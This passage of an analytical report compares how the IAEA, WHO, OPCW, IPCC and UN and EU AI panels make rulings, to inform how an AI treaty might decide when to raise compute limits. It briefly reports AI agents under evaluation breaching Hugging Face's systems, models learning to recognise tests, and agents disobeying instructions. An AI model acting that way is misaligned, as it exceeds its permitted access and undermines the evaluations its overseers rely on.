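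A few months later the Board dealt with Egypt in the same way, probably in part because it had just let South Korea off. Egypt had failed to declare fuel rods, thorium and uranium, including 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, which is used to make reactor fuel and to prepare uranium for enrichment. Egypt said it had been unsure of its obligations. Its defenders could say that the amounts were small, that some of the work was decades old and that Egyptian scientists had published parts of it. Goldschmidt answers that some of the experiments ran until about 2003, and that a state could excuse any secret activity by publishing a paper about it.

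Goldschmidt also compares the quantities with Iran's. Iran had used about 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride in undeclared experiments, six times the amount Egypt had failed to declare, and nobody on the Board called that trivial. Quantity alone cannot explain the different rulings. The better explanation, which Goldschmidt also gives, is that investigators found no sign of military involvement or a policy of concealment in Egypt or South Korea, whereas Iran had hidden many aspects of its programme. This seems a reasonable ground for responding more harshly to a breach by Iran, but the Board used it to decide whether there had been a breach at all.

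The Board delayed its finding on Iran. An exiled opposition group exposed two secret nuclear sites there in August 2002, and in November 2003 the Director General reported on Iran in the same damning language he would later use about Libya. By then Iran had promised the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, at a meeting in Tehran, that it would suspend enrichment and admit inspectors more widely. The three governments had signalled that they would not seek a referral to the Security Council if Iran kept its word. Governments were also bitterly divided over the invasion of Iraq. The Board voted to find Iran in noncompliance on 24 September 2005, 22 months after the report, and referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2006.

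The delay may have been sensible diplomacy, but Iran could afterwards point to South Korea and Egypt and ask why the Board had singled it out. Goldschmidt would therefore make findings of breach nearly automatic, while Findlay doubts that any definition could cover the ambiguous cases.

### The finding of 2025 and the referral of 2026

The current dispute began when inspectors found uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025, the Board ruled that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over these sites amounted to noncompliance. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline. Two of the 35 members did not vote, according to DW.

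The Board again made its finding well before it reported to the Security Council, this time almost fifteen months before. It agreed to the report on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. One member could not vote because it had not paid its contributions, according to diplomats in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). A state that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote unless the General Conference excuses it.

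The finding dates from June 2025, when the IAEA's Board adopted *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), in which it "finds" that Iran's conduct constitutes noncompliance. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), adopted on 10 June 2026, the Board "recalls" that conclusion and regrets that Iran has not remedied the breach. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and links it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors visit nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. But Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, points out that the Board adopted the finding the day before Israel began bombing, so it cannot have rested on what Iran did afterwards.

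Other votes on Iran followed a similar pattern. USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* records a vote of 20 to 2 with 12 abstentions in June 2024. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025) reports that the Board voted 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions in November 2025 to demand information about Iran's enriched uranium. The June 2026 resolution passed by 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions, and Venezuela could not take part, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026).

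### The same votes under other rules

Of the 22 states that voted for or against the 2025 finding, 19 supported it, but those 19 were just over half of the 35-member Board. The next table applies other common rules to the same votes.

| Rule | Finding, June 2025 (19 in favour, 3 against) | Referral, September 2026 (23 in favour, 3 against) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting (the actual rule) | Passes, with 12 votes needed | Passes, with 14 needed |
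| Majority of all 35 members | Passes by one vote, with 18 needed | Passes, with 18 needed |
| Two-thirds of those voting | Passes, with 15 needed | Passes, with 18 needed |
| Two-thirds of all 35 members | Fails by five votes, with 24 needed | Fails by one vote, with 24 needed |
| Consensus | Blocked by three objections | Blocked by three objections |

Both rulings would still have passed if the threshold had been two-thirds instead of half, as long as the Board counted only those voting. They would have failed if the rule had required two-thirds of all members, because an abstention would then have had the same effect as a vote against. Drafters of an AI treaty who require a two-thirds majority without saying whether it is of all members or only those voting would leave out the more important part of the rule.

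Whether the 2026 referral of Iran to the Security Council passes also depends on whether the state in arrears counts towards the total. If it does, the sponsors need two-thirds of 35, which rounds up to 24 votes, and they have 23. If it doesn't, they need two-thirds of 34, which rounds up to 23, and the referral passes. An AI treaty that suspends members' votes, for debts or for breaches, should therefore say whether those members still count towards the total.

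These counts assume that governments would have voted the same way under a different rule, and some surely would not have. Under the actual rule, a government that wants to offend neither Washington nor Tehran can abstain, knowing that this will probably not change the result. With a threshold of 24 votes, it would have known that abstaining helped Iran. The sponsors would also have lobbied harder, and in September 2026 they would have needed only one more vote. They could also have softened the text. Crisis Group reports that an earlier resolution, which expressed "profound concern" at Iran's lack of cooperation, passed by 26 to 2, enough for two-thirds of all members.

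A consensus rule would probably have led to another chairman's conclusion like those on South Korea and Egypt, because Russia and China opposed both rulings outright and the sponsors could hardly have offered them a finding mild enough to accept. After the 2026 vote, Iran's diplomats complained that the Board had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually". IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports a Foreign Ministry spokesperson's remark that about a third of the Board had not supported it. That fraction is correct, but the Statute has never required more than a majority.

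### Was the referral political?

Before the September 2026 vote, Iran, Russia and China argued that the Board was using a technical procedure for political ends. In the *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), which Iran's Foreign Ministry published, they called the 2025 finding "politically motivated and far-fetched" and said it had paved the way for attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. They also said the referral had no legal basis and would only make the situation worse.

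Iran's ambassador set out the legal case in more detail in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), calling the draft "a political tool, not a technical document". He argued that the Statute requires credible and verifiable proof of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of even a gram of material. He also argued that Iran could not safely admit inspectors to its damaged sites while attacks continued. He said the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for their safety, and that treaty law excuses a state from obligations that unforeseen events have made impossible to perform.

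France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which sponsored the resolution, replied that they were only completing a step the Statute already required. In a joint speech, the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they described the resolution as "technical and balanced" and said the Board had repeatedly put off its duty to report, most recently in June 2026, to give Iran time to cooperate. Speaking for the same four governments in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) acknowledged that safety concerns had disrupted inspections, but cited the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out.

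The sponsors' argument about evidence is stronger. The Statute refers to "any non-compliance" and does not require proof that a state has diverted material. The agency's own examples of noncompliance include obstructing inspectors and failing to declare material. The Board based its finding on Iran's failure to explain the uranium at the undeclared sites, and the Director General had concluded that Iran did not declare nuclear material and activities at three of them. Najafi's argument from impossibility is somewhat persuasive for the sites that were bombed, but it cannot excuse six years of poor cooperation before the bombing.

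The sponsors are less convincing about the timing. If the duty to report was as strict as they said, it is hard to see how the Board could keep postponing the report for diplomatic reasons. If the Board was free to wait, then it chose to act in September 2026, when one of the sponsors was at war with Iran. The Statute does not require a member with such a stake to stand aside. The finding itself looks sound, but governments with their own interests decided when to make it, and they made no such finding against South Korea, a state they favoured more.

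The Security Council will probably not act on the referral, because Russia and China can veto any new measures.

### Ruling that all is well

These rulings all concern breach, so they are a good guide to only one of the jobs an AI body would have. The Board cannot find a state in breach without a majority, so a low voting threshold helps protect other states. If an AI board used the same threshold to decide whether to raise a compute limit, the protection would be easier to remove. In the Board's June 2025 vote, 19 of 35 governments voted in favour and 11 abstained. The same result on an AI board would have raised the limit for the whole world.

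The agency gives one ruling that resembles a judgement of safety, the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. To reach it, the Secretariat must find no indication that the state has diverted declared material and no indication that it has undeclared material or activities. The second finding is much harder to make because inspectors are looking for something that may not exist. They check whether the state's declared programme makes sense as a whole by comparing it with inspection results, satellite images, scientific publications and information from third parties.

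The Secretariat can draw the broader conclusion only about a state that has accepted an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency developed the protocol in the 1990s, after Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while inspectors were regularly checking its declared material. UNIDIR's guide notes that none of the eight states in the noncompliance cases had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. None of them could therefore have received a mistaken broader conclusion before its violations came to light. This is encouraging, although a state with something to hide is also less likely to volunteer for closer inspection.

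South Korea's case shows both kinds of ruling. In 2004 the country was the subject of a special report on undeclared experiments. It then cooperated fully under its new Additional Protocol, and for 2007 the Secretariat, the inspectors' side of the agency, concluded that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This conclusion appeared in the Secretariat's annual report to the Board and did not require a majority vote by governments.

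An AI agreement could borrow some of this by not allowing a higher limit to be considered until developers had given inspectors enough access to notice a problem, and by making any favourable ruling subject to annual renewal. The technical judgement would be harder to copy. Nuclear inspectors check whether known kinds of material are where they should be, and physicists can estimate how much of it a bomb requires, but nobody can say how many failed control tests would be equivalent to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. A ruling on a higher compute limit would also have to be a forecast, whereas the broader conclusion does not predict what a state will do next year.

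The inspectors can also report that they cannot reach a conclusion. The agency did this in its report for 2025, because it had been unable to verify the nuclear material Iran had previously declared. The report neither found that Iran had diverted the material nor ruled it out. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board may report the state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, so the uncertainty counts against Iran. An AI treaty could likewise leave the limit unchanged when a panel's tests are inconclusive.

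## Could a scientific panel give the ruling?

At the IAEA, governments make the ruling after inspectors report. An AI agreement could instead give that power to a panel of scientists, whose findings would change the parties' legal duties without further approval. For example, if the panel found that control methods worked for models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would rise to 10²⁵ FLOP without a government vote. If the panel were only advisory, whoever made the decision could ignore its findings. The organisation Finke proposes would have the power to rule, but no existing AI panel does.

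One argument for letting scientists rule is that the question is largely technical. Ministers would have to consult scientists anyway to judge whether a control method works, and scientists who serve in a personal capacity have less reason to care which country benefits. Governments on the IAEA's Board treated similar breaches differently depending on which country had committed them. Governments would face the same temptation when deciding whether to allow a higher compute limit, which might be worth a lot of money to some of their companies.

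However, a panel that excludes governments completely may produce excellent findings that no government feels bound to accept. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments trust institutions that respond to their priorities, while scientific credibility requires freedom from those governments.

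Finke has a more specific objection, which would hold even if everyone trusted the panel. Governments could accept the panel's estimates and still disagree about the ruling. The parties might ask a council of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years, both with the agreement and without it. If the agreement made little difference, it could end. (Finke's sentence reverses this test, so that the agreement ends if it makes people much safer, which must be a slip.) Suppose the council estimates 1% with the agreement and 2% without. One government may think that halving the risk is worth almost any delay, while another may think that new medicines are worth an extra percentage point of risk. They may also worry about different harms.

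A council that turned its estimate into a ruling would be deciding for every party how much risk is acceptable, and Finke expects that this would make states less willing to join. Governments could instead write the acceptable level of risk into the treaty and leave only the estimate to the experts. They could also ask the experts narrower questions. Finke suggests a list of technical problems whose solutions would provide a foundation for safe AI, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Experts could agree that a problem had been solved without agreeing on how much risk is tolerable. Somebody would still have to decide which problems belong on the list, and Finke doesn't think solving any one of the candidates would be enough.

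### How experts certified the end of smallpox

The best precedent is the eradication of smallpox, whose more severe form killed about three in ten of those who caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967. Eradication would allow every country to stop vaccinating, so it worked much like a relaxation condition, and either kind of error would have led to deaths. The vaccine killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time, so a false refusal would have caused more of these deaths. After a false clearance, smallpox could have returned to a population that was losing its immunity.

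A WHO expert committee set the criterion for smallpox eradication in 1971, years before anyone could apply it to the whole world. A country had to go at least two years without a known case, with surveillance active enough to have found one. The surveillance requirement was essential because a country that isn't looking for smallpox will not report any cases.

Health officials in countries where smallpox had recently spread compiled their records, and international commissions of outside experts then visited to check them. Investigators looked for pockmarks on the faces of children born after the supposed last outbreak. They sent samples from suspicious rashes to laboratories and followed up rumours. In 1978 the WHO offered a reward of $1,000 to anyone who reported a genuine case.

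The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977. The following year the disease killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school. Even this criterion then needed some judgement. The experts did not restart the two-year wait, because the virus had come from a laboratory and was no longer spreading in nature.

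A Global Commission chaired by the virologist Frank Fenner reviewed the worldwide evidence on smallpox eradication and signed its certificate on 9 December 1979. The certificate did not oblige any government to act. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO member states sit, declared smallpox eradicated in resolution WHA33.3. It also endorsed the commission's advice that countries stop routine vaccination and that the WHO keep a reserve of vaccine. Governments therefore made the formal ruling, though the commission's work had left them very little to dispute.

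The eradication of smallpox was unusually easy to judge. The virus had no animal host where it could survive unnoticed. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, and many survivors were scarred for life. Symptoms appeared about twelve days after infection, so a chain of infection could have stayed hidden for two years only if dozens of successive patients had gone unnoticed. The commission also had to judge whether smallpox was still spreading, which is much easier than predicting how a new technology will behave. If it had been wrong, doctors would have recognised the new cases and could have used the vaccine reserve.

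An AI panel would have few of these advantages. The UN's AI panel reports that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising tests, which a virus cannot do. There is also no equivalent of a vaccine reserve for a system that has already escaped control. An AI treaty could still follow the same order, in which experts set the criterion long before they knew whom it would favour, outsiders checked each country's evidence, and governments voted last.

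### When the advisers disagree

The smallpox vaccine also protected people against mpox, a milder related disease, but that protection faded in the decades after vaccination stopped. In 2022 mpox spread to dozens of countries where it had rarely appeared, and the WHO had to decide whether this was a "public health emergency of international concern", its highest alert level at the time.

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every state, the WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern after hearing from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice but need not follow it, and must also consider the scientific evidence, the risk of international spread and information from the affected countries.

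The committee met on 21 July 2022 and could not agree. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told reporters that nine members had opposed declaring an emergency and six had favoured it. He declared one anyway on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing. The committee had also been divided in January 2020, over the new coronavirus in China. That time, under the same rule, Tedros waited a week, until the committee met again and supported a declaration.

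Giving the Director-General this much freedom is defensible for health emergencies. States don't have to follow the recommendations that come with a declaration, and the recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Tedros ended the mpox emergency the following May. If he was wrong to declare it, the harm was limited. If an AI treaty used the same rule for its compute limit, one official could raise the limit against the advice of most of the experts. It would be safer to let the official only tighten the limit, as with the emergency power in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

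### The AI panels that exist

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which looks like the closest candidate for giving the ruling. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from any one country or employer. They review existing research and publish an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", along with shorter briefs when they see a need. Their remit excludes military AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel will not set rules or enforce standards, and its findings do not need UN approval.

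The UN Secretary-General chose the 40 panel members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly approved the whole list in a single vote on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained, objecting that the member nominated by Russia had close links to Russian state institutions. Britain urged the members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it.

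Britain had to ask because the resolution contains no voting rule for the panel's findings. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed procedures, so they passed a vague text and left the panel to write its own procedures. An earlier proposal from Oxford, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have had an Advisory Council approve the final report by consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

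In its first report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. On 21 September, the panel published a brief about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When announcing the brief, the panel warned that stopping this incident did not assure that humans could reliably control AI agents (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The brief took far less time than a full assessment by the UN's climate panel, which Oweke says takes six or seven years, but such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the AI panel's annual reports.

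The International AI Safety Report is older and less formal. Britain launched it at a summit in 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and gave its chair, Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). Governments named representatives to an advisory panel, where they could comment and dissent. The Irish representative objected in the interim report that its tone was "excessively negative". The second edition came out in February 2026 with more than 100 contributing experts and, according to a release carried by PRNewswire (2026), advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Because one person controls the text, disagreement on the panel cannot block the report, but a treaty could hardly give one person the same power over a compute limit.

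Only the European Union's panel can start a legal procedure by formal vote. It helps enforce the EU's AI Act, and the Commission, the EU's executive, appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026. They may issue a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the law's test for systemic risk, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of all members for an alert, or 31 votes if every seat is filled. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to act on it or close it. Only a third of the members, or 20, are needed to ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the AI Office can refuse the request.

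An AI treaty could sensibly copy the lower threshold for information, because it lets a minority who suspect a problem try to get the evidence they would need to persuade the others. The alert itself is still advice, though the AI Office must answer it.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents and self-improving AI. The European Commission mentions no qualified alert in its account of the panel's work, which it updated on 5 November. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which it can do without an alert.

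| Body | Who chooses the members | How it decides | Effect of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | No rule in the resolution; the first report claims "broad consensus" | Informs governments |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international organisations nominate the advisers | The chair had full editorial control of the first edition | Informs governments |
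| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Simple majority of members for an alert | The AI Office must act or close the alert |

None of the three has the task of ruling that AI is safe enough to proceed. The EU's panel can raise an alarm but has no procedure for giving an all-clear. The UN's panel could in principle report that a control method works, since that is a scientific finding and not a policy, but it reviews published research and has no mandate to test models. A treaty that relied on the UN's panel would also need the United States to accept the findings of a panel it voted against. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in its 2027–28 session.

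Governments that wanted stricter independence could adopt the EU's rule that panel members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could compromise their impartiality. The UN only requires its panel members to disclose such interests, and Oweke counts four of the 40 whose main job is at a large American technology company. But a total ban would exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models, because they work for the companies that build them.

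The three bodies also overlap in membership. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's, so agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than it looks. He also signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. None of this is a reason to doubt his work, but a government that disliked the findings would bring it up.

### Can experts yet tell whether AI is safe?

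A scientific panel asked today whether a condition like "reliable control methods exist" had been met could say fairly confidently that nobody has shown that it has. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions and growing evidence that some already disobey them. It also calls evaluation methods underdeveloped. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable.

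The ruling becomes hard later, when some methods appear to work and researchers disagree about how far to trust them. "TASTE" (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gives a rough idea of how much experts might differ. It tested how often AI models chose the same proposal as experts from each of 92 labelled pairs of AI safety research proposals. The paper estimates that humans would match the experts' labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model matched them 60% of the time.

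The 77% measures agreement with the experts' labels, which could themselves be wrong. If the experts shared a mistaken belief about which research works, a person who saw the mistake would score worse than one who shared it. Deciding whether a finished method is safe to rely on is also a different task from choosing the better of two proposals, and it could be easier because there would be results to examine. Still, if informed people disagree with the expert choice on nearly a quarter of pairs, a panel asked for a ruling should expect dissent even when all its members are competent and honest.

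Better tools for seeing inside AI models would help. One condition Finke sketches requires a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain in terms of intelligible features, the concepts the model computes with. An expert could check such an explanation instead of guessing from the model's behaviour. But in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team is turning from that goal to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are progressing better, and Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A treaty that demanded a complete explanation might therefore keep its limit in place for a very long time,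 even if researchers found another way to make AI safe.

The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. This is a serious problem when governments are deciding whether to impose a restriction, but less serious once a limit is in place that stays by default, because late evidence then delays the benefits of AI instead of exposing people to the danger. Experts who cannot yet judge would at least have time to learn, provided that the agreement lasted and the limit was updated as algorithms improved.

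### Measuring "broad scientific consensus"

If a treaty borrowed the words "broad scientific consensus" from the Statement on Superintelligence, someone would have to measure the consensus, and there are at least three ways to try.

The simplest way to get a ruling from scientists is to survey them. Finke proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which remedies look promising, but expects that for now the answers would be contradictory and show no clear majority. The organisers would first have to decide who counts as an expert. If they asked everyone who publishes on machine learning, most answers would come from people who have never worked on safety, but safety researchers chose their field because they were worried about the risks. Companies could also encourage their many research staff to respond.

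The wording of a question can also change experts' answers a great deal. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when machines would outperform humans. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about all tasks, but not until 2116 when it was about all occupations. The two questions sound nearly alike, yet a treaty that relied on such a forecast could get a very different result depending on which word its drafters chose.

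A panel vote avoids the problem of who responds, because the membership is fixed, but whoever appoints the members has a great deal of influence over the answer, so governments will put pressure on the appointments. The UN panel's disclaimer shows another weakness. Its members broadly support a long report, but we can't tell from this how many would defend any particular sentence, and a treaty's limit might depend on a single sentence. The panel would need to vote on the exact question in the treaty and publish the count and the dissenters' reasons. How many votes should be enough is a separate problem.

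The third method is structured elicitation, in which experts give probabilities privately, read each other's reasons, and then revise their answers. A coordinator combines the results, sometimes giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. Answering privately makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to dominate, and governments can compare the combined probability with a level of risk they have already agreed to accept. But nobody has a track record of predicting the effects of superintelligence, and skill at forecasting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over.

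Discussion may not lead the experts to agree either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and forecasters with excellent records debated threats to humanity for months. At the end, the typical AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the typical skilled forecaster put it at 0.38%.

When experts remain this far apart, the method of combining their estimates can decide the ruling. Suppose a treaty allows a higher limit if the estimated risk of catastrophe is below 2%. Nine members of a panel say 1% and the tenth says 50%. The limit rises if the treaty uses the median, which is 1%, but not if it uses the mean, which is 5.9%. The median would be the same however high the tenth member's estimate was, while the mean lets one member block the other nine by giving a large enough number. Governments would have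 to choose the method in the treaty, before they knew which ruling it would lead to.

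## How do expert findings become politicised?

An expert finding is politicised when states' interests influence a conclusion that should rest on evidence. Governments can choose the scientists, restrict the question, cut the budget or withhold evidence, and when the experts have finished they can edit the text or vote against it. Each of these methods has been used in other international bodies, though governments did not always get the result they wanted. With these options, governments rarely need to order a scientist to change a number.

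### People and mandates

In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Robert Watson replaced. Watson chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, and had spoken forcefully about global warming. In 2002 the US government backed a rival candidate, Rajendra Pachauri, and the member governments elected him by 76 votes to 49.

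Replacing Watson with Pachauri as chair of the IPCC didn't make its findings milder, if that was the aim. In 2001, under Watson, the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007, under Pachauri, it raised this to "very likely". Hundreds of authors write each IPCC assessment, so replacing the chair doesn't change much. It would matter more on a small AI panel, or on one whose chair controls the text.

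Governments can also have officials dismissed. In April 2002 the United States persuaded members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, to dismiss its Director-General, José Bustani. The United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent inspectors there a year before the invasion. Of the 98 governments taking part, 48 voted for dismissal, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he was not reinstated.

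A government that cannot choose the experts may still limit what they can find. OPCW inspectors in Syria could report that chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A separate inquiry, run jointly with the UN, blamed both the Syrian government and the Islamic State group for chemical attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed it, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* recounts.

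Britain responded by asking OPCW members to let the organisation's staff identify the attackers. Under the Convention, members should seek consensus, but if they cannot reach it they can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. On 27 June 2018 they adopted the British proposal by 82 votes to 24, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), when 71 votes were enough. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, also counts 26 abstentions. If abstentions had counted towards the total, the proposal would have needed 88 votes and failed by six.

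Russia's objection was mainly legal. Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, argued that no part of the OPCW had a mandate to assign blame, that members could create one only by amending the Convention, and that attribution belonged to the UN Security Council. Russia has a veto in the Security Council, and any member can defeat an amendment to the Convention by voting against it. Russia could therefore have stopped the proposal by either route, and Syria could have stopped an amendment.

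Supporters replied that the Convention already makes its members responsible for reviewing compliance, which they could hardly do without knowing who had carried out an attack. Britain said the proposal was "not about choosing sides in big power politics". The supporters seem to have the better argument, because naming an attacker establishes a fact and does not coerce anybody. Still, countries other than Syria's friends also had doubts. India voted against all five amendments that Britain's opponents proposed, and then against the British proposal.

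### Money and evidence in Syria

The opponents next targeted the budget. In October 2018 the OPCW's Executive Council voted on the spending plan for 2019, which included money for the new investigations. According to McLeish, 27 members voted in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions. The budget fell one vote short, because approval requires two-thirds of all 41 Council members, or 28. A month later it passed in a vote of the full membership, where abstentions don't count towards the total, by 99 to 27 with 18 abstentions. If an AI panel's budget needed approval from two-thirds of all members every year, a minority could easily block its funding without disputing any of its findings.

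The new investigators have now issued five reports. In four they blame the Syrian Air Force, and in the other they blame Islamic State for a 2015 mustard gas attack on the town of Marea. The finding against Islamic State is only weak evidence of impartiality, because no government was defending the group.

The government of Bashar al-Assad refused to let the investigators into Syria and did not answer their requests, so they had to work from outside, as the latest OPCW report (2026) shows. It concerns a chlorine attack in October 2016 that injured at least 35 people in the town of Kafr Zeita. Assad's officials had denied using chemical weapons, so the investigators examined whether somebody could have planted the gas cylinder to frame the government.

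An expert calculated from the damage that the cylinder had hit the ground at about 120 metres per second, and nothing near the site was high enough for a cylinder dropped by hand to reach that speed. Another expert ran more than 40,000 simulations of drops from aircraft. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack showed a red-brown colour on the brass valve. Chlorine gas causes this colour and corrosion soon covers it, so the cylinder could not have been an old one from an earlier attack.

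The investigators concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" a Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinder. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court uses. The investigators also cannot make a noncompliance finding. That is up to the OPCW's member governments, which suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

After Assad fled in December 2024, the new authorities gave the investigators access and documents for the first time. In May 2026 an OPCW team found a "significant amount" of chemical weapons and related material that Syria had never declared, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The discovery shows that Assad's government had been hiding evidence,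 and not merely refusing to deal with investigators it thought biased, though it does not prove that each of the earlier attributions was right.

Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that its latest finds needed to be verified in a "depoliticized manner". The strongest support for this complaint comes from the attack on Douma in April 2018. An OPCW inspector's engineering assessment, leaked in 2019, concluded that the two gas cylinders had probably been placed there by hand. The OPCW's official report did not adopt that view. In 2023 the attribution team reconsidered the possibility with outside experts and concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders. A group of governments opposed to impunity for chemical attacks has since praised the team's work as "professional" and "impartial", in the French Foreign Ministry's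 *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons* (2026). The ballistics are better evidence than either the praise or the Russian criticism because other experts can check them.

### How governments edit a climate summary

Governments approve the outline of an IPCC report before its authors start writing. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that this gives them an opportunity to define the report's mandate. Scientists then write the chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers, and revise both after comments from experts and governments. Finally, delegates from up to 195 governments meet the authors, usually for about a week, to go through the summary line by line. A sentence stays only if no delegation maintains an objection. The authors check that each change still matches the chapters.

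Governments treat the chapters more lightly than the summary, "accepting" them without discussing each line (IPCC, 2024). Later changes of substance must be necessary to make the chapters consistent with the summary. Adjusting the scientific text to fit the negotiated one seems backwards, although the IPCC does list these changes in writing.

Governments' fights over particular lines are well documented. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a reference to cumulative emissions, the total amount of carbon dioxide humanity has ever released. *Changing climate change* reports that the summary's authors had heard rumours of trouble and prepared their text accordingly. The reference survived. The following year, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from another summary. Robert Stavins, who led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that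 delegates had cut about three-quarters of the text on his subject. The cut material stayed in the underlying report, which far fewer people read.

In 2023, delegates from countries that produce fossil fuels and meat weakened an IPCC climate report's wording on both, according to press accounts collected in Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*.

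These cases are the most dramatic and may not be typical. Katharine Mach and her team analysed how the summaries changed during review and approval. Carnegie Science reports that they found the text generally got longer, though politically sensitive passages might shrink. In the final session, delegates mostly wanted fuller examples and more relevance to policy.

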